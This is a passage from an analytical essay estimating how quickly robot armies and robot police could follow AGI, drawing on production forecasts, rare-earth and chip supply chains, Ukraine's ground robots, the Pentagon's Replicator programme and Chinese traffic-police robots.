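The estimates are also not fully independent of *AI 2027*. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, came up with ideas that inspired the parts analysis, and Kokotajlo gave feedback. Denain and Rivière still estimated a much slower buildup. Even the top of their "plausible" range for humanoids after three years is below the million robots a month produced in *AI 2027* one year after superintelligence. The two figures are compatible only if most of the robots in *AI 2027* are simpler machines or superintelligence speeds up the parts industry enormously.

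### Magnets and export controls

Robot motors use strong permanent magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron, often with small amounts of dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium are rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. A humanoid needs 2 to 4 kg of these magnets, according to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*. The consultancy Adamas Intelligence gives about 4 kg for an advanced humanoid.

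At 4 kg of magnet material each, 1.3 million humanoids would need 5,200 tonnes. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* estimates that industrial robots alone will use 18,300 tonnes in 2026, more than three times as much. Ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 tonnes, more than twice what industrial robots use. Magnet makers would have to expand to supply that much, but Chinese makers are already expanding, and robot makers are redesigning motors to use less magnet material.

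Industry participants told S&P Global that supplies of magnets and battery metals were a critical bottleneck for robots. In the same article, the managing director of Adamas Intelligence said that output of copper, lithium and magnets would have to increase several times over, but he was discussing Musk's prediction of 10 billion robots by 2040, and an army would need a tiny fraction of that number.

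A more immediate danger is that China could refuse to sell. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, exporters have needed a separate licence for each sale of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium. In 2025, Musk told investors that the controls on magnets had directly limited Optimus production, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*.

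China announced much broader controls in October 2025 but suspended them after trade talks with the United States. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licences for the seven elements remain in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that a ban on selling goods with both civilian and military uses to the American military also remains in force. If China applied the ban strictly to magnets and other robot parts, the United States could have enough robots for its warehouses but struggle to supply an army with them.

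China depends much less on American parts than the United States does on Chinese ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Unitree's G1 humanoid no longer contains any American components, whereas robot parts labelled as American rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* reports that building the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China. A government in a hurry might pay double, but it could not immediately replace a supplier that stopped selling, whatever it paid. Denain and Rivière's world totals leave out this risk because they treat the world's parts as a single pool.

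### Chips and suppliers with no rivals

Chips account for only 5 to 10% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to Evidence Engineering. They could still be in short supply, and a robot missing even a five-dollar chip is useless. Denain and Rivière mention chips only as a possible limit on drones, at volumes of hundreds of millions a year.

Advanced chips depend on a few companies that would be very hard to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Davidson and Kokotajlo have debated whether such a supplier could delay a company that had the world's only superintelligence and wanted to build its own industry.

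Kokotajlo thinks ASML could not delay the AI company for long. The company could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers far more to work for it instead and build its own machines in under six months. He considers ASML close to the hardest supplier to get around, because robots, ordinary manufacturing and raw materials have many more suppliers. A dozen companies would struggle to act together against a rich customer.

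Davidson agrees that ASML is one of the hardest cases but expects it to take longer to replace. Much of its knowledge is in its employees' heads or on offline computers. It also built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a far more efficient newcomer would need many months to catch up. Other parts of the chip industry have weaker monopolies, and each could add a delay.

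He thinks Kokotajlo's best argument is that the AI company might keep its monopoly on superintelligence for years. ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one if a competitor were only a few months behind, but it would gain nothing by waiting if there were no competitor.

This dispute matters more for an industrial explosion than for a first robot army. Expanding advanced chip production requires ASML's machines, but the plants that already supply phone makers could probably make processors for a few million robots if they prioritised those orders. The robots might still need large data centres for harder computations, as they do in *AI 2027*, and would then compete with every other use of AI for computing capacity.

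Kokotajlo also describes a way to avoid relying on all these suppliers. He gives a probability between 5% and 50% that superintelligences could design and build microscopic machines in under three months by running many experiments at once in existing laboratories. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5%. If superintelligences did this, world gearbox production would hardly affect the lag, but neither has offered a calculation for this route like the ones for gearboxes and magnets.

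## Longer estimates and the reasons for them

Some forecasters expect robots to take decades to spread, even after someone has built one that works well. In his discussion with Ajeya Cotra for Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee allowed 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. His median for AI that needs no humans at all is 50 years. He puts the chance of that within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years.

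The 50-year and ten-year figures are for a much harder goal than a robot army, since the AI would also have to operate the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. A government that replaced its soldiers with robots could still buy chips from factories staffed by people.

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for mass production is closer to the lag, but it starts from a finished robot rather than from AGI. Cotra recalled him saying online that AI might have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. If it did, and his median was right, AI would still need people for another 40 years or so after that. Mass production would take up at most half of that time, and building a good enough body and automating the last few jobs would take up the rest.

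Cotra asked Lee to suppose that everyone agreed the robots' bodies were good enough, and that output was doubling from 1,000 robots to 2,000 and then 4,000 a year. Lee accepted that growth is predictable once it has started. At that rate, manufacturers would have made 1.3 million robots, one for each American on active duty, by the 11th year and a billion by the 20th, which is the slow end of Lee's range. They would reach both totals six years sooner if they started from the third-quarter pace of 2026, about 64,000 a year. The timeline therefore depends heavily on whether today's humanoids count as the start of the trend. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good brains, while Lee thinks their bodies fall short too.

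### What the other long estimates date

Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year within five years depends on converting car plants. He says large industries typically take decades to build, and that a standard path could take as long as 20 to 30 years. If a superintelligence worked 2 to 10 times faster, as he guesses, that would take 2 to 15 years.

Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030, according to *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank expects 3 billion to be in use by 2060, about 2 billion of them in homes. To reach that total if each robot lasted ten years, output would need to grow only about 23% a year after 2030, compared with nearly doubling each year from 2026 to 2030.

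The bank's analysts base this on ageing workforces, labour shortages, rising wages and high staff turnover, which they think will make humanoids worth buying before the robots match human ability. Their argument doesn't involve AGI, so the forecast is not an estimate of the lag. It is more useful as a baseline for how the robot industry might grow without AGI, and the industry is already behind it. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research's count of just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. To reach 90,000, manufacturers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

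Other late dates are for AGI itself. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the automation start-up Mechanize, told Patel in 2025 that AI was missing several major abilities. By their count, AI had gained one about every three years, each time after a roughly thousandfold increase in computing power. They thought there was room for only one more such increase before the cost became a sizable share of world output. Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu about five years sooner. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Both men expect explosive economic growth eventually, so their late dates for AGI do not imply a long lag after it.

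Economists have forecast even slower change by projecting from the present. Erdil said that the economist Robin Hanson likes to extend the trend in how much of the economy AI has automated, which would put full automation centuries away. Erdil rejects that method. Binder complains that a Nobel laureate's widely cited analysis in effect froze AI's abilities at their 2023 level, and so estimated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Neither approach covers what would happen after AGI.

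The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea generally takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Finished software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale, as it did with shipping containers and electric power in homes.

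| Forecaster | Counted from | Until | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | A prototype with human abilities | 100 million to a billion robots | 10–20 years |
| Lee | The interview | AI that needs no people | 50 years (median) |
| Cotra | The interview | AI that needs no people | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Todd | Robots that can do many physical jobs | A billion robots a year, at an ordinary pace | 20–30 years at the long end |
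| Bank of America | 2026 | 3 billion humanoids in use | 34 years |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | About 20 years |
| Brooks | The start of deployment at scale | A reshaped world economy | Over 50 years |

The reasons behind these estimates are worth testing because each could lengthen the time from AGI to a robot army, although none of the estimates measures that time.

### Touch and dexterity

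Brooks has built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories. He makes his fullest case against the current ones in his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, which starts from the machine-learning successes that robot companies hope to repeat. Systems for recognising speech, labelling images and writing text all learned from huge amounts of data, but people had already worked out how to capture the right signals. Telephone engineers, for example, had found which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

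Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away because of how robots were being trained. At the time, Tesla and Figure, another humanoid company, relied mainly on videos of people's hands, which don't record touch. People rely on touch more than they realise. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) adds that robots in real use may become markedly more dexterous but will still be "pathetic" beside human hands after 2036.

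One of Brooks's readers pointed out that sceptics had made much the same argument about language, wrongly claiming that a machine could never master words without experience of the things they refer to. The same reader conceded that language models had the whole internet to learn from, while no comparable archive exists for dexterity. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, in place of human touch. Brooks didn't object, and said he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. His case is therefore mostly against one training method, and an AGI could choose a better one, though somebody would still have to collect the data. Researchers at MIT, for example, have already tried attaching a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that it records contact while a person guides it.

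Binder doubts that robots need such good hands. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. A factory built for robots could also mount tools directly on their arms. Lee partly agrees, and told Asterisk that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots and expects plenty of robots in 15 years, many of them with wheels and simple grippers. He objects to the claim that humanoids will soon do any manual job without changes to the job. His objection is a good reason to doubt that robots will quickly replace every manual worker, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could staff factories designed for them.

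Results from 2026 weaken Brooks's case without refuting it. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, it closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, up from zero for the earlier model. Its success rate rose from 29% to 75% at moving a hanging cup to a table, and from zero to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. This is rapid progress, but a robot that fails to sweep up rubbish nearly half the time is still of little use for cleaning.

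Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that hands are also getting cheaper as Chinese suppliers compete, but developers have yet to prove that hands with several fingers can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. Cotra told Asterisk that she would like to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether nobody yet knows how.

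### Reliability and repair

Lee worries more about whether a robot can keep doing a job than whether it can do it once. He told Asterisk that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, the robot will never pay for itself, no matter how many the factory makes.

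How long robots last affects the size of a force as much as how many are made. A country making 1.2 million robots a year would have about 100,000 working at any time if each lasted a month, and 3.6 million if each lasted three years. That difference equals about five doublings of output.

There is some evidence that robots can last for years. According to Brooks, one of his Sawyer robots, which has a single arm and no legs, had run for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, equivalent to four years without a break, when it was shut down in late 2025. Walking humanoids are a long way from this. In the same January 2026 review, Brooks wrote that their battery lives were measured in minutes and that they could neither recharge themselves nor get up after a fall.

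Lee also wrote that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. That claim is harder to maintain after DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. Humanoids on working production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose the length of the trial, the number of attempts or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a line needed one bracket a minute and each failure meant one bracket, a 4% failure rate would cause about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. A factory might tolerate that with a person standing by, and Lee expects this mixture of people and machines to last a long time.

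Lee suspects that matching some of the human body's advantages, such as its ability to heal a cut finger, may require a technology quite unlike steel and plastic, which could take decades to develop. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might develop small biological machines and skip the humanoid stage. Lee's point matters less for an army than for AI that has to survive alone, because an army can repair or replace its robots.

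Lee told Asterisk that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so by that test he should already be somewhat less confident. But he would also look for humanoids taking over a growing share of ordinary jobs, and most of the new robots entertain people or collect data.

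### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee suspects that the difficulty of moving chip workers' undocumented skills from Taiwan to America may be what holds back new chip plants. If so, robots that could do the physical work would not speed things up much. He expects that factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people to deal with machines that go wrong.

Cotra expects the profits from AI chips to pay for capturing this knowledge, but Asterisk's Clara Collier pointed out that the incentive is weaker for the thousands of less valuable parts further up the supply chain. In response, Cotra pointed to general-purpose robots. AI first mastered narrow tasks such as chess, each with its own method, and later learned coding, conversation and essay writing together through very broad training. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

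This dispute matters more for AI that needs no humans than for the lag, because a state building a robot army after AGI could still ask its engineers and technicians about anything not written down. Unwritten knowledge could cause real delay with new products, because nobody has it yet. Tesla's trouble with misaligned parts on its Optimus line in 2026 supports Lee to that extent. AGI might find the causes of such faults sooner, but only after production had started and the faults had appeared.

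### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Lee's intuition that physical technology always takes longer than people expect comes from his reporting on robots that already worked. Six years before the interview, he visited a university campus where Starship's delivery robots, essentially boxes on wheels, were bringing people lunch at four miles an hour, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, but guessed that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins all contributed.

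Driverless cars have taken longer. In 1987, Brooks saw a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis. According to Brooks, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco by August 2026.

Most of those decades went into making the software good enough, and AGI would shorten that part, so the years after the software worked are a better guide to the lag. The record for those years is less discouraging. Brooks guessed that Waymo had about 1,000 cars on San Francisco's roads in December 2025, and its licence allows a fourfold increase.

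Waymo also still depends on people. During a power cut that month, its cars repeatedly sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. According to Brooks, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. An AGI could handle the cars' requests, but it would need a robot nearby to close the door.

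Warehouses are adopting humanoids slowly too. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Manufacturers worldwide now ship 1,000 humanoids about every six days.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He expects AGI workers to spread more like skilled labourers arriving in a country than like cars or trains, because employers already know how to use skilled people. He also notes that businesses and households took up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer, which is some evidence against Brooks's rule that software takes 20 years. The comparison with labourers is most convincing for software, as Binder himself suggests, and weaker for robots, which need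 spare parts and service contracts.

Binder's view is easier to reconcile with Lee's given his argument that leaving a few tasks to people matters little. If machines took over 95 to 99% of a typical job, as Lee expects, production could grow 20- to 100-fold before it ran short of workers, by Binder's reasoning, and he expects someone to automate the remaining tasks by then. AI could therefore need people for 50 years, as Lee predicts, even if robot output reaches the tens of millions within a few years of AGI, as Binder predicts.

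When a reader suggested that technology now spreads faster than it used to, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking "this time is different". *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes his work 40 years ago in a field that is now central to drones and mobile robots but took 30 years to start becoming practical. But he chose his examples to illustrate a rule, and none of them involved AGI helping with the engineering.

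Two other examples in Brooks show how much the pace of expansion depends on who is paying. SpaceX increased Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. If humanoid output grew at that rate from 64,000 a year, manufacturers would take nearly seven years to make a total of 1.3 million. Germany, after more than a thousand test launches, fired 3,172 V-2 missiles in the last eight months of the war, starting in September 1944, while Falcon 9 has flown 582 times in 16 years. The V-2 was far cruder and had to work only once, but the German government was at war and did not have to wait for customers to be convinced.

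### Regulation

Full-sized walking robots keep their balance by driving powerful motors hard, and one that falls can swing its metal legs into anyone nearby. According to Brooks, doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy and raises the energy in its movements by at least the same factor. He advises people to stay three metres away from these robots and expects regulators to keep them out of spaces shared with people until someone invents a safer way of walking. The emergency stop button that industrial robots must have is also a problem, because cutting the power can make a humanoid fall over.

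A commenter who seemed to work for the humanoid maker Agility replied that factories already keep many robots in separate work areas, so humanoids could start there. The commenter called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could safely leave those areas. Brooks answered that "all future timelines are conservative until they are not". The 24 months end in late 2027.

Regulators may also set higher standards for robots than for people. Todd thinks this could limit demand for some years, as it has with self-driving cars, and that a public backlash could keep robots out of many kinds of work altogether.

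Binder agrees that rules will slow deployment but doubts that they could stop it, because factories would move to another state if one American state banned the robots, and China could end up with a vastly larger industrial base if the United States refused them. This is a good argument that some country would go ahead, but it doesn't show when any particular country would. Workplace safety rules could keep humanoids out of a country's shops and care homes for a decade but have little effect on how soon its government had its own robots, since the government writes the rules and can exempt itself.

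## Whether armies and police would be automated on the same timetable

A government that exempted its robots from safety rules would still need time to turn them into a deployed force, and most published estimates of the lag leave that time out. Recent military programmes give some idea of how long it takes, although all of them have so far still needed soldiers.

### Replicator's missed deadline

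In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By that summer the armed forces had received only hundreds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase until shortly before the deadline, said thousands more were on contract and still being manufactured, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025).

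Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator as deputy secretary of defense, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman write in *Move Fast and Scale* that the Pentagon can take one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose equipment to match. Replicator's officials worked on these steps in parallel and approved the first batch in under four months. Troops received the first machines about nine months after the programme was announced. Congress was slower, passing the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passing a regular one for 2025, although Replicator needed only about $1 billion over two years. By Hicks and Sherman's account, the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025, but they can't say whether it has since met its goal.

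They also describe a faster precedent. During the Iraq war, Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed through the purchase of tens of thousands of armoured vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon relied on proven technology, kept its requirements to a minimum, tested the vehicles while factories were making them, and had an almost unlimited budget. Robot soldiers would be new technology, so testing them during production would be much riskier. AGI could speed up the testing and do most of the paperwork in days, but Congress would still have to vote on the money.

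Officers may resist too. The US Navy spent more than a decade on a surveillance and strike drone for its aircraft carriers and ended up with a refuelling tanker. Hicks and Sherman quote analysts who blame the Navy's attachment to its existing ways of working, though they allow that choosing a tanker may have been right.

The Pentagon has since set much larger targets. Its Drone Dominance programme is to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. In Senate testimony, West (2026) gave a lower goal of more than 200,000 by January 2028. By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 20,000, 10,000 fewer than it had forecast, and deliveries had begun (Breaking Defense, 2026). That was about four months after it named the competing companies, so a simple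 weapon can reach troops quickly after a contest. But soldiers fly these drones, and each drone can be used only once, so buying more of them does little to reduce a government's dependence on human enforcers.

Money may soon be less of a constraint. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the group that took over Replicator, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million. Funding at that level would test how fast a peacetime army can absorb such machines when it can afford them.

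### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine has moved much faster because it is at war and short of soldiers. Its industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Official figures suggest a lower 2025 total of 11,000 or 12,000, since the Ministry of Defence's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) describes 22,000 as nearly double the number contracted the year before. Even that would be more than five times the 2024 deliveries.

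Ukraine's ground robots are also carrying out more supply and evacuation missions, with 7,511 in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Robots at work* (2026). The monthly number doubled about every four months. Much of the growth came from units that had never used ground robots before. The number of units using them rose from 117 to 230 in the first half of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. That works out at an average of just over 60 missions per unit in both January and May.

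Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *First 100,000 FPV drones delivered to Ukrainian military* that small attack drones reach Ukrainian units an average of seven days after the units order them through the state's online marketplace. Ground robots take longer to arrive. Euromaidan Press reported that by mid-May 2026, units had ordered 3,062 through the marketplace and received 1,028.

Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that they have to modify almost every robot they receive before using it, often adding cameras and a satellite terminal. About 200 models are in use, so finding the right spare part is difficult. One manufacturer said that units found it harder to buy an extra battery than a new robot. Experienced instructors are scarce, and their advice goes out of date in about six months. According to The Strategist, training an operator can take a soldier away from the front for a few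 months, and some brigades can't spare anyone for that long.

The 93rd Brigade had been using ground robots for three years by June 2026, but most of the units now using them started much later. An army in desperate need therefore took more than two years to get from early trials to widespread use, and it still had no settled doctrine. AGI could shorten this a great deal by training operators, writing manuals and spreading each unit's lessons to all the others overnight, but it would do less about a lack of batteries.

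### How many people the robots still need

Ukraine's ground robots protect soldiers more than they replace them. A robot can carry a wounded person to safety, a trip that can otherwise endanger a medic and two stretcher-bearers. But an operator drives the robot remotely and makes the key decisions, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. Brigades also have workshops of 10 to 12 people in their drone battalions to repair and adapt the robots. When a robot gets stuck in mud or its battery dies, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to recover it, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*.

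RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, and predicts that they will support infantry rather than replace it for the foreseeable future. The manufacturer Tencore has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, but said that only "a very small number" were fighting (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, 2026).

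Some of the fighting robots have done well. One held a position for over a month, and in April 2026 RAND called the capture of a Russian position by robots a milestone. A larger attempt failed in the autumn, when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots towards Russian lines without soldiers and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026) reports this in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, though the account seems to come from the Russian side. Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

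AGI would be most useful as a replacement for the operator. Tencore says its AI has already driven ground robots along a front-line route for 17 hours (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). According to RAND, this is hard to do on a large scale because a robot that drives itself across a battlefield needs a lot of computing power. Putting the computers on board makes each robot more expensive and complex, while keeping them elsewhere requires a radio link that the enemy can jam. The robots in *AI 2027* have the same weakness. Replacing the mechanics would require robots that can repair other robots in a muddy field, which is harder than driving.

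### Police robots in 2025 and 2026

China's army doesn't publish comparable figures. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the army's official goal is to modernise by 2035, partly by adopting AI, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. Much more is public about China's police, who have started putting robots on the streets.

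The best-documented group is in Hangzhou, which has stationed 15 wheeled robots at busy junctions since May 2026. They copy the arm signals of traffic police and warn people who ride without a helmet or cross on red. They have no guns and no power to arrest anyone, according to *China deploys robots to help police control traffic*, a Reuters story in The Citizen. The manufacturer, SUPCON, says the robots move between set positions on their own from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., while officers monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

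| Place | Robots | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | 15 on wheels, since May 2026 | Directing traffic, warning offenders, answering questions |
| About eight cities, including Hangzhou | Nearly 50 of the same kind by August 2026 | The same |
| Shanghai | 2 humanoids, reported in July 2026 | Directing traffic, patrolling, spotting offences |
| Shenzhen, Longgang district | At least one humanoid | Whistling and gesturing at offenders |
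| Shenzhen | Humanoids, number unknown, from May 2026 | Patrolling with a police tactical team |

The two humanoid robots directing traffic in Shanghai serve as auxiliary officers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026). SOFX's *China fields first robot traffic police squad* mentions the tactical team's humanoids but gives no details of what they can do. Robots also direct traffic in Kashgar and Ordos.

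These are very small numbers, and the claims about results are hard to check. SUPCON says its robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings in Hangzhou and helped to cut two common offences by over 45%, but Reuters could not verify this and the city's traffic police didn't comment. In late June the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) reported that the 15 robots had worked a total of 647.7 hours. That is 43 hours each, or about five days' work at the eight to nine hours a day SOFX reports. Either the figure dates from early May or the robots were idle for most of the next two months.

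Authorities in Longgang, China, also want robots to help with drink-driving checks, initial work at accident scenes, and collecting evidence of traffic offences, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang*. Chinese companies showed humanoids designed for riot control at a Beijing conference in 2026, according to the OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026). The exhibits show that manufacturers expect customers, though deployment is still a long way from exhibiting a robot.

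### The same factories, different jobs

Robot soldiers and robot police would depend on the same industry for motors, gearboxes, batteries, cameras and navigation software, so a shortage of gearboxes would delay both. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and the same factories could make patrol robots. The timetables differ because of what happens after production.

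Armies can use robots even if some are destroyed. According to TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*, Ukraine loses 10 to 15% of the ground robots it deploys, at about $30,000 each, and considers the losses worthwhile if they save soldiers. Armies can also use machines that can only find or destroy targets such as tanks. Police, by contrast, have to patrol, calm people down, remove drunk people who refuse to leave bars, search and restrain people, and guard them in custody, every day and among civilians.

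Mistakes also matter more in police work. SUPCON says its robots recognise offences with over 95% accuracy. If 5% of their 170,000 warnings were wrong, about 8,500 people were warned by mistake, which is annoying but harmless. American police make roughly seven million arrests a year, and the same error rate would mean 350,000 wrongful arrests. Armies make terrible mistakes too, but the victims are usually foreigners, who can't vote in the country responsible and can rarely sue it.

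The law reinforces this difference. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight, while police in most democracies may kill only to stop an immediate threat to someone's life. The Belfer Center found no global agreement regulating military AI, only several non-binding frameworks. The European Union's AI Act excludes technology made exclusively for military use but covers many police uses. A European government could therefore face more legal obstacles to buying police robots than military ones.

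Public opposition has already stopped police in San Francisco from using robots to kill. Dallas police had done so in 2016, when they killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. In 2022 San Francisco's city supervisors voted to let their police use robots this way in emergencies, but reversed the decision a week later after a strong public reaction. Voters have much less say over what an army buys, partly because so much of it is secret. Hicks and Sherman say they withheld details of Replicator from the public so that China wouldn't learn them, and some members of Congress complained that even they struggled to get information.

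Foreign rivalry pushes armies to automate quickly, because a country whose army automates late could lose a war, and police face no real equivalent. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in a Forethought podcast how an economy twice the size of a rival's could bring a 30-year lead in technology, about the gap that Aschenbrenner thinks decided the Gulf War. In peacetime, though, rivalry doesn't remove every delay. The US started Replicator out of fear of China, but Congress still didn't pass a budget on time.

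### How many machines each would need

The United States has more soldiers than police officers, while China has about the same number of each. A 2018 federal census counted about 788,000 full-time officers in American state and local forces, and federal agencies had another 137,000 in 2020. China's government reports two million people in its armed forces and about two million police. These figures leave out China's many auxiliary officers and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with riots and is usually estimated at around half a million.

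| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty military | 1.3 million | 2 million |
| Police officers | 925,000 | 2 million |
| Residents per police officer | 370 | 700 |
| Robots needed to cover the same police hours | 220,000 | 480,000 |

The last row assumes that officers work 40 hours a week and that robots work all 168, with no time off for charging or repairs. The Hangzhou robots work 11 hours a day, and on that schedule the number would roughly double.

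Replacing every American soldier and police officer one for one would take 2.2 million robots. If output after a demand shock ended in the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, the world would make at most about that many in the first three years. But if police robots could work around the clock, supplying the police as well would increase the army's order by only a sixth. With output doubling every year, factories would need less than three extra months to make the additional robots. The number of robots needed is therefore a minor reason for the two timetables to differ, provided the police robots are good enough to do the job.

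China has far fewer police robots than these numbers, and the ones it has can only do traffic duty. SUPCON expects almost 200 to be in use by the end of 2026, or one for every 10,000 officers. If the total doubled every six months, it would take more than five and a half years to reach 480,000. After AGI, manufacturers with spare capacity could grow much faster than that, since police orders would be a small part of their sales.

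### Turning an army inward

A ruler might not need robot police if a robot army could do police work. An automated army would already have its depots, repair crews and commanders, so it could be on the streets within days of an order. Davidson points out that it would also fire on protesters if ordered, unlike many soldiers.

City streets are also easier for robots than battlefields. The main obstacles RAND identifies to robot infantry are rough ground, enemy fire and jamming. A capital city has paved roads, its government usually controls the mobile networks, and protesters rarely have mines or attack drones. A government could therefore be able to use robots to intimidate its own citizens before it could use them to win a war.

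This argument is strong on crushing open resistance but weak on governing afterwards. Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies, and most of its small attack drones can only explode. Such weapons can kill protesters, but they can't check papers, question witnesses or take someone to prison. A ruler who relied on them would have to choose between doing nothing and using extreme violence. The ruler would still need human police for everything in between, and those police could refuse orders.

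As long as robots need operators and mechanics, those people could refuse orders too. But there are fewer of them than the infantry they support, and they work far from the crowd, which might make it easier for them to obey.

Laws against using soldiers as police would not necessarily delay the use of military robots for policing. American law generally bars the army from enforcing domestic law, but the Insurrection Act lets a president make exceptions, as George H. W. Bush did during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. A president would therefore not need a new law to send robots instead of soldiers, and any legal safeguard would have to be built into the machines.

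### Where police might come later, and where they might come first

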